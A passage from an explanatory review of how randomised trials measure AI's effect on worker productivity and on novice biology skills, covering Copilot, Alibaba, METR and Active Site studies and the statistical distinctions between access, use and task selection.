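Cui and colleagues weighted the data twice to deal with these difficulties. Within each experiment, they gave more weight to the weeks when the arms differed most in their use of Copilot. Without this step, the combined estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, and the Microsoft estimate falls from 27.4% to 10.5%. The weighting is sensible, since weeks when both arms use the tool equally contain little information about its effect. But as the researchers acknowledge, it changes the estimand if the effect changed over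 time, for instance because Copilot improved.

The 26% estimate is an average of the three experiments, weighted by precision. The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers but has 6% of the weight. Weighting the firms by number of developers would give about 43%, with a standard error of about 27 percentage points. Precision weighting is better for estimating an effect that all three firms share. If the effect differs between firms, the 26% is the average effect for a mix of developers that no company employs.

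Only the Microsoft experiment shows a statistically significant rise in pull requests on its own, and that result depends on how the weeks are weighted. The estimates for the other two firms are positive but not statistically significant. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimate was −39.2%, with a standard error of 36.8, and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this abandoned experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%, which is still significant. The evidence favours some gain for the developers who adopted Copilot, but the size of that gain is very uncertain.

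Cui and colleagues also looked for signs that adopters gain more or less than other developers would. They compared the LATE with a non-experimental estimate, based on how developers' output changed when they adopted the tool. This estimate was lower than the LATE at Microsoft (7.6%) and higher at Accenture (52.7%), so they suggest that different kinds of people may adopt in different firms. The comparison is weak evidence for this because, when almost nobody in the control group had Copilot, nearly every adopter was a complier, so both methods estimated an effect on much the same people. The gaps could equally come from chance, from the later months when control developers adopted too, or from developers trying Copilot just as their workload changed.

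In their abstract, which also appears on Microsoft's page for the paper, Cui and colleagues limit the 26% increase to "developers using the AI tool", and they identify it in a footnote as a local average treatment effect (LATE). One sentence in their results section instead describes the increase as one among developers in general. A reader who took that sentence at face value would expect access to have more than five times its estimated effect.

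### When use varies from one chat to the next

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the effect of access and the effect of use. In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a four-week trial with 5,940 customer-service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. It gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution. These agents could send a suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it.

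| Outcome | Effect of access (ITT) | Effect of going from no use to use in every chat (LATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant effect | No significant effect |

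The LATE of −27.6% estimates the effect of going from no use to use in every chat, but only 6.2% of the agents with access used a suggestion in every chat. Another 17.9% never used one, and the average usage rate was 28.7%. The estimate therefore extrapolates mostly from partial use. If agents tended to use the assistant in the chats where it helped most, using it in the remaining chats would save less time than the estimate implies.

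Ni and colleagues' definition of use raises the same exclusion problem as the strict definition of a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. They record use only when an agent sends a suggestion or copies it into the chat box, so an agent who reads the diagnosis, finds it helpful and types a reply from scratch counts as not using the assistant. They tested for such effects among agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found none that were significant. This is reassuring about those agents, but it cannot show whether agents who sent some suggestions also learned from others they read but did not send.

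### Which effect does an employer need?

An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the ITT, because it pays for every licence, including those that workers ignore. The ITT from the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial implies that 100 licences would save about 130 to 140 hours of email time a week. The LATE gives the same total when multiplied by the matching number of users, either 36 regular users at 3.6 hours each or 70 users of any kind at 2 hours each. An employer who mixed the definitions, taking the 3.6 hours from one version of the paper and the 80% usage rate from another, would expect 288 hours, about twice the correct total.

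The ITT predicts the effect of new licences only if workers take them up as they did in the trial. Uptake depends on how the employer presents the tool, as the reminder emails at Microsoft showed. It also changes over time, and Cui and colleagues warn managers against forecasting from the low adoption at the start of their experiments. They suggest that the LATE may be a better guide to the gains, since developers across the industry were adopting coding assistants rapidly. That would be right if late adopters gained as much as early ones, but the experiments could not measure the gains of late adopters, who were never-takers while the experiments lasted.

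An average over many firms may also be a poor forecast for one of them. Firms in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial differed in how they trained workers and encouraged use. Average meeting time hardly changed, but *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reports significant increases at some firms and significant decreases at an equal number of others.

The LATE is more useful to an employer that wants to know how the tool affected the people who adopted it, perhaps because the employer is considering withdrawing it from them. The LATE also matters more when the supplier charges by use, as Cui and colleagues point out, because unused licences then cost nothing.

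Neither effect predicts what would happen if an employer made use compulsory. Suppose that 60% of developers adopt a coding assistant voluntarily and complete 18% more tasks, roughly as at Accenture. If everyone starts from the same output, the average effect of compulsory use is

0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × x,

where x is the effect on the never-takers, which the trial cannot estimate. The average is 18% if they gain as much as the others, but about 7% if the tool lowers their output by 10%.

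In the Alibaba trial, the fifth of agents with the highest customer ratings beforehand used the assistant in 18.3% of their chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest-rated fifth. Ni and colleagues estimate that access lowered the top group's ratings by 0.283 points and raised the bottom group's by 0.812. If these estimates are right, compulsory use would increase use most among the highest-rated agents, and it would lower their ratings.

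However, some of the estimated effect in the bottom group may be an ordinary drift back towards the average. Agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, with or without AI. Yet the ratings of treated agents in this group rose by 0.797 points, slightly less than the estimated effect, which implies that similar agents in the control group did not improve at all. The same drift would make the top group's ratings fall, but it less easily explains why using the assistant also made that group's customers more likely to return within ten minutes with the same problem.

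Forcing people to use the tool would also change how they use it. At Alibaba, agents used suggestions more often when the assistant had identified the problem correctly, judging by the category that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The LATE is the effect of this selective use. Agents who had to use every suggestion would also use the bad ones. Weaker pressure may have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers adopted Copilot to satisfy their managers, while Microsoft developers were freer to decide based on whether they expected to benefit. This could help explain the higher LATE at Microsoft, although the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect differed between the firms.

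Finally, compulsory use would also give the tool to a worker's colleagues. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, few of the workers' colleagues had access, and Dillon et al. found changes mainly in habits that people can change alone, such as how they handle email. The effect on meetings was no larger among workers with more colleagues who had Copilot, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The trial therefore cannot show how meetings or shared work would change if everyone used Copilot.

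## Whose speedup, and on which tasks, do METR's developer experiments measure?

Researchers in the GitHub Copilot experiments counted pull requests, so a developer who split the same work into smaller pieces would have looked more productive. The research organisation METR avoided this problem in two experiments by having developers define their tasks in advance and then record how long each one took. It also randomised whether AI was allowed for each task, instead of for each developer. In early 2025, permission to use AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the second experiment, which began that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI in one group of developers and 4% less in another, though neither reduction was statistically significant. All three figures are averages over tasks that developers were willing to have randomly assigned, and by late 2025 many developers were no longer willing.

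### The early-2025 experiment

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

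Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that are long out of date. The developers completed 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it wasn't, taking an average of two hours per task.

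Allowing developers to use AI increased their completion time by 19%. METR (2026), the report on the later experiment, gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The estimand is an intention-to-treat effect with tasks as the units:

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

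When AI was allowed, developers could use as much or as little of it as they found helpful. In a sample of screen recordings, they prompted no AI model on 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI on 3 of the 54 tasks where they had agreed not to. Permission therefore raised the share of tasks done with AI by about 78 percentage points. If the recordings are typical, dividing the 19% slowdown by that share (on a logarithmic scale, because the effect is a ratio) gives a slowdown of about 25% on the tasks where permission led the developer to use AI. This calculation overstates the gap between permission and use, because the 16.4% ignores AI autocomplete, which developers used on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks. Becker and colleagues once describe the 19% as what happens "when developers use AI tools", but the difference between use and permission matters little here compared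 with the workplace trials.

It is surprising that allowing developers to use AI slowed them down, because they could have ignored a tool that didn't help. If they had known how AI affected their speed, and had cared only about speed, being allowed to use it could not have slowed them down on average. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led the developers to use AI too much. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The 19% slowdown therefore reflects the developers' judgement about when to use the models as well as the models' quality.

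The definition above compares average times, but the researchers estimated the 19% slowdown from the logarithms of the times, which gives each task's proportional change equal weight. The two methods can disagree. If AI cuts a one-hour task to half an hour and lengthens a ten-hour task to twelve hours, the average change on the logarithmic scale is a 23% reduction, but total time rises by 14%. In the experiment, the ratio of average times showed a 34% slowdown. Much of the gap between the two figures arose because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Adjusting for that difference leaves a slowdown of about 22%, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

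The choice of tasks and developers matters more. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and one participant described them as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". The tasks did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, which suggests that people new to a project might have had a different result. METR did not draw the 16 developers at random from a larger group, so the interval of +2% to +39% mainly expresses uncertainty about these developers. The interval became somewhat wider when the researchers allowed for variation between developers as well as between tasks.

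Becker and colleagues do not present this result as general. Their abstract specifies experienced developers, mature projects and early-2025 tools, and the paper lists conclusions that readers should not draw, such as that AI does not speed up these developers on any task. They were also careful about subgroups. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI, which could have been attributed to practice. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had had more than 100 hours of experience. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

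### The late-2025 experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole programming task on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, under the same rule that a developer must describe a task before learning whether AI is allowed. METR published the results in February 2026:

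| Experiment and developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) appears to make this mistake, since it describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged".

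The swing from +19% to −18% does not isolate the effect of better AI, because six of the original 16 developers did not return, and the rest chose different tasks and were paid a third as much. The estimated time saving was smaller for new developers than for returning ones, even though many of the new developers came from smaller and younger projects, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

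METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this view mainly on conversations with participants. It calls the experiment's own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### How selection changed the result

Some selection happened before randomization. It changed which developers and tasks the average covers but left the comparison between the two arms fair. Selection that happened afterwards can make that comparison misleading.

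METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers because more of them refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse by giving developers who disliked working without AI less reason to do it. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the pay cut because both changed at the same time. Either way, the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay out. The early-2025 experiment may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant said afterward that he was unlikely to join another such study.

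Developers who joined could still keep tasks out of the experiment. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take AI two hours but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 9 hours each for 80 ordinary tasks and to 2 hours each for the other 20.

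| Tasks submitted | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 hours | 760 hours | −24% |
| The 80 ordinary tasks and 10 of the others | 900 hours | 740 hours | −18% |
| Only the 80 ordinary tasks | 800 hours | 720 hours | −10% |

Randomisation works perfectly in all three rows. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the −10% is correct for those tasks and wrong for the developer's work as a whole, however large the experiment. To recover the overall effect, researchers would need to know two more numbers:

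overall effect = (1 − w) × effect on submitted tasks + w × effect on withheld tasks,

where w is the withheld tasks' share of the time that all the work would take without AI. METR knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks, but that is not the same as w, and it could not measure the effect on tasks that it never received. The new developers' −4% shows how much this matters. If AI would have cut the time for withheld tasks by 80%, and w is 10%, the overall effect is about −12%. If w is 30%, it is about −27%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, which would limit the bias but still leaves a wide range.

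METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. That follows only if the tasks the developers withheld were the ones on which AI would have helped most. They chose those tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and in early 2025 they had been wrong even about whether AI would speed them up.

An outside reanalysis gives some evidence that, by late 2025, developers' expectations were informative about which tasks AI would speed up more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's released data to estimate a 6% speedup over the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast, before the coin toss, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

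These are valid subgroup effects, because developers made the forecasts before they knew the assignment. But TFD reports no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour threshold after finding that a high threshold widened the gap between the groups. TFD also made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half the sample was missing and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped the most favourable tasks and developers in the data, which raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD does not present this figure as a best guess. It could still be too low, because data on submitted tasks contain little information about tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

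After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI arm. This makes the finished tasks in the two arms no longer comparable. Suppose that half the tasks take 4 hours without AI and half take 12, and that AI cuts each by a quarter. The true averages are 8 hours without AI and 6 with it. If developers abandon half of the 12-hour tasks when they cannot use AI, the average for finished tasks in that arm falls to 6.7 hours, and AI seems to save only 10% of the time. If they abandon all of them, the average falls to 4 hours, and AI seems to make work take 50% longer.

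Adjusting for forecast length, as Becker and colleagues did in early 2025, would correct much of this error when forecasts are accurate, but not when developers abandon tasks because they turn out to be harder than forecast. Unfinished tasks were a smaller problem in the earlier experiment, where developers failed to complete 7 tasks with AI forbidden and 6 with AI allowed. Excluding every developer who left such a task unfinished gave a slowdown of 21%, close to the main result.

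Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how much time they had spent on a task. Others reported differences in the quality of their finished work, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Developers may deliver different work even when the task description is fixed.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

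Even if every developer had joined, submitted every task and finished it, METR would still have had to decide which tasks to average over. People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. A developer's typical week today contains different tasks than one in 2021, and AI may speed up one of those weeks much more than the other.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define three measures. In each of them, an uplift of 1.33, or +33%, means that the work would take 33% longer without AI. (On this scale, METR's −18% becomes +22%, and its 19% slowdown becomes −16%.)

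- **Uplift on old tasks** takes the tasks that a person would do in a world without AI, and divides the time they take without AI by the time they take with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** does the same for the tasks that the person chooses once AI is available.
- **Uplift in value** divides the value of what the person produces with AI by the value of what the same person would produce without it, when the person can choose the best mix of tasks in each case.

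In its note on the three measures, METR illustrates them with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to half an hour but does not help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

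The old tasks took 8 hours and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with AI, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, an uplift of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift in value of 1.41.

In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

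| | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the right-hand column, AI speeds up documents by a factor of 1 (no change) and pull requests by a factor of 5, and the engineer always divides the day equally between them. The three results are the harmonic (1.67), geometric (2.24) and arithmetic (3) means of 1 and 5. Researchers who agree about the effect of AI on every task could still report that it makes the engineer 67% or 200% more productive, depending on which mean they use.

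The value measure lies between the other two because the engineer chooses which tasks to do. In the first example, the old tasks take only six hours of the day with AI. The engineer could use the remaining two hours to do a third more of every task, which would raise value by 33%, and will choose a different mix only if it is worth even more. So value rises by at least 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have completed two-thirds of them in a day. The mix the engineer actually chose without AI must have been worth at least as much as those two-thirds, so value with AI is at most 1.5 times value without it.

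This reasoning requires that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. Cunningham and Whitfill state this condition as value being "homogeneous of degree one". It fails if, for example, nobody needs more than four documents and four pull requests a day. AI would then let the engineer go home two hours early but would not raise the value of the work, even though uplift on old tasks would still be 33%.

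The reasoning also requires people to choose their tasks well, so the ordering can reverse when they misjudge what AI is good at. Suppose that AI halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves from four hours of pull requests a day to six. The engineer now produces four documents and six pull requests. Uplift is 33% on old tasks, 25% on new tasks and 22% in value. METR mentions other reasons for a reversal, such as people using AI now to learn skills for later. The developers in the early-2025 experiment misjudged AI badly, so the usual ordering may not have applied to them.

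When people do choose well, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill use "Cadillac tasks" to mean work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of them began building personal apps when Claude Code became able to produce a working app from one request. Suppose such an app would take 100 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, but is worth only two hours of ordinary work. If someone spends one hour of an eight-hour day on apps and gets no help from AI in the other seven, their uplift on new tasks is (7 + 100) ÷ 8, or more than 13-fold, but the value of the day's work rises by only an eighth.

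Researchers can also mix old and new tasks in one calculation without noticing. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of the work tasks, weighted by wages, in a US government database of occupational tasks. They also estimated that it cut the time for a typical request by 80%, a fivefold speedup, and multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5. METR objects that the 11% describes broad categories of old work, such as translating documents, whereas the fivefold speedup describes the particular requests that people chose to send to Claude. If people send Claude the translations that it does best, the speedup for all translation is smaller, and 17% is too high.

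METR's experiments measure something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a footnote to a later survey. Developers listed their tasks knowing they had an even chance of being allowed to use AI, so they had reason to leave out tasks that made sense only with AI.

This affects how to interpret the withheld tasks. A 20-hour job that AI can do in two hours may be one the developer would never have started without AI. It would then count as a new task, and leaving it out brings the experiment closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. If the developer would have spent the 20 hours anyway, leaving it out biases the estimate of uplift on old tasks too. METR surveyed developers about whether they had withheld tasks, but its report does not separate these two cases. METR's claim to have found a lower bound is therefore more certain for uplift on new tasks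 than for the other two measures.

### METR's measurements since February 2026

METR considered several ways to fix the design. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would prevent developers from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to take part. So far, METR has mostly turned to other kinds of evidence instead.

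From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. We would expect this gap if people think of new tasks when asked about speed. The estimates themselves are less reliable than the gap between them, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers in early 2025 had been about their own speedup, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

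Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer value from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. Under the square-root formula from the example above, the uplift in value is √8, or about 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for AI helping less with important code. Others at METR disagree with him.

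His estimate does not come from a trial, and much else changed at Anthropic over those years. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the early-2025 experiment, Becker and colleagues observed that developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's rough central estimate from the same experiment, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

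METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examines Anthropic from inside. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. These estimates measure how fast a company's models improve, which also depends on computing power and other people's ideas, so a doubled pace does not mean that each researcher works twice as fast.

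The newest randomised result is from METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

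This design removes the main causes of selection in the earlier experiments, because developers don't have to work without AI and don't choose the task. But the 1.8 is only the effect of replacing one AI model with a better one, on one task that METR chose and at one level of performance. Multiplying it by an earlier estimate would not give the effect of Fable 5 compared with no AI, because the developers in the earlier experiments worked on different tasks with different tools.

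METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish-language index of its research notes up to that date, lists no newer trial comparing developers with and without AI. METR's latest estimates of AI's effect on developers are therefore the −18% and −4% from late 2025, which predate every model in the pilot.

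## What do trials of biological misuse measure, and for whom?

Researchers cannot ask people to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so trials of misuse measure substitutes, such as harmless laboratory work, answers to difficult questions and written plans. Students, paid evaluators and biologists take the place of people who want to cause harm as participants in these trials.

Studies of biological misuse can appear to contradict each other because they measured different outcomes. They also reported their results on different scales, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. In the largest laboratory trial, access to AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks. A study of computer-based tasks reported that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate". Anthropic found that its models helped biologists write better laboratory plans,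 but none of the plans was complete.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

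Both arms could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the control arm.

The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, all with harmless materials. The primary outcome was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues defined their estimand using the terms of the drug regulators' guideline, which is unusual for a study of AI. The estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three tasks. They used a treatment-policy strategy, so people who left early still counted in the arm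 they started in. This is an intention-to-treat effect of access to AI.

They also reported a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In the table, P is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference:

| Outcome | People included | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
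| All three core tasks | All 153 | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.759 |
| All three core tasks | 128 regular attenders | 7.8% (5 of 64) | 6.3% (4 of 64) | −1.6 (−11.5 to +8.2) | 0.754 |
| Cell culture | All 153 | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 68.8% (53 of 77) | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture | 128 regular attenders | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | +17.2 (+1.5 to +31.8) | 0.025 |

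The primary result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed. With a control rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

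### What happened when 25 people were left out

The cell culture result crosses the usual threshold for statistical significance only in the per-protocol analysis. The counts suggest a simpler explanation than AI helping more when people followed the protocol. Among everyone randomised, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a difference of 11. Among regular attenders, 51 succeeded with AI and 40 without it, also a difference of 11.

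The attendance rule removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. Only two of the people removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so both success rates rose. The AI arm still had 11 more successes than the control arm, but each arm now had 64 people instead of about 77, so the gain grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

The P-value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues registered this choice in advance, but a two-sided test would roughly double both P-values, to about 0.12 for everyone and 0.05 for regular attenders. They also did not adjust for testing four individual tasks as secondary outcomes, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill.

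A larger problem is that attendance came after randomisation, so AI could have affected it. A control participant who kept failing might have stopped coming, while a similar person with AI might have felt encouraged to continue. It is reassuring that the two arms lost almost the same number of people and that those who remained had similar backgrounds, but different kinds of people could still have left each arm.

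Hong and colleagues describe the per-protocol estimate as the effect under ideal adherence. To calculate that effect, they would need to know how the 25 excluded people would have done with full attendance. Suppose that attending more sessions would not have turned anyone's success into failure. If full attendance would have led every excluded person in the control arm to succeed, but no additional people in the AI arm, the effect of AI would have been 0.4 points. In the opposite case, it would have been 27.9 points. The per-protocol estimate of 17.2 points lies within this range, but the trial cannot show that it is correct, even before allowing for chance.

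The 17.2 points are not a local average treatment effect (LATE) either, because the per-protocol analysis selected people by attendance rather than by whether their assignment changed their use of AI. Someone who attended every session but hardly used a chatbot could remain in the analysis, since a single web search satisfied the separate engagement rule.

The trial's records allow a rough estimate of the LATE. In the AI arm, 75 of the 77 participants used the models, and the other two withdrew within 48 hours. If nobody in the control arm used AI, dividing 13.6 points by 0.974 gives a LATE of 13.9 points. Four control participants said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help study. Counting all four as users raises the estimate to 14.7 points. The estimated effect of using AI in this trial was close to the effect of having access to it because almost everyone complied.

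The abstract gives the cell culture result for everyone randomised, so Hong and colleagues did not present the per-protocol result as the average. They are less careful in the discussion, which states that access to AI improved cell culture performance. An exploratory analysis gives this claim some further support, since the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with an interval from one to eleven days.

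That analysis has a different estimand, which is how long success would have taken if nobody had left. For people who left, it uses data only up to the day they left. This works only if they would have progressed like those who stayed, and the low success rate among the excluded participants gives some reason to doubt that. The trial makes a benefit for cell culture likely but does not firmly establish it.

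### Effects on later tasks

Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. Hong and colleagues warn that this makes the effects on individual tasks hard to interpret. The difference between the arms is still a valid estimate of how access to AI affected the chance of finishing a given task within eight weeks, but it does not isolate how much AI helps someone who has already reached that task.

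The success rate for virus production was 11.8% in the control arm and 18.2% in the AI arm, a gap of 6.3 points that was not statistically significant. Participants in the AI arm were about 25% more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more of them could attempt virus production. If AI had given no help with virus production itself, and these extra people had succeeded at the same rate as the others, the gap would still have been about 3 points.

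Trials can also measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. However, a participant can complete several more steps without producing a usable result.

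### The 1.4-fold effect on a "typical" task

The abstract also reports that AI increased success on a "typical" task about 1.4-fold. Hong and colleagues estimated this using a model they fitted after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. The model combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill and in how much AI helped with each task. Such a model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for all the tasks, so the estimate for a task with few successes depends partly on results from tasks with many.

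Borrowing had a large effect on the estimate for the primary outcome. The observed risk ratio was 0.79, which favours the control arm, but the model's estimate was 1.32, which favours AI. Its 95% credible interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.)

The 1.42 is the model's prediction for people and tasks outside the trial. The interval is 0.74 to 2.62, and under the model, the ratio has an 85.5% probability of being above 1. The organisers chose five tasks, and the model treats them as examples of a hypothetical wider class of similar tasks. A "typical" task would have meant something different if the organisers had left out micropipetting, which about four-fifths of participants completed, or added another task as hard as molecular cloning.

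The 1.42-fold figure also does not describe a whole project. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, well below the 1.42³, or about 2.9, that would result from multiplying a 1.42-fold gain across three tasks. The 1.42 is a reasonable summary of thin data, but the trial was not designed to measure that effect and did not observe it.

Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift on a task is probably modest, and that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. They sensibly warn against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and the models date from mid-2025.

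### When "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger number. Its participants worked on computers ("in silico") instead of in a laboratory. The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The results section labels this the interval for an odds ratio and reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

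These two accuracy rates give a smaller ratio. Dividing 17% by 5% gives a risk ratio of 3.4, so novices with AI were about 3.4 times as likely to answer correctly. The odds give a larger ratio:

- without AI, 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053;
- with AI, 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205;
- odds ratio, 0.205 ÷ 0.053 = 3.9.

The odds ratio is 3.9 instead of 4.16, and rounding could explain the difference. For example, 4.7% without AI and 17% with it would give about 4.15.

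An odds ratio can also be converted directly into a risk ratio if the control group's success rate, p, is known:

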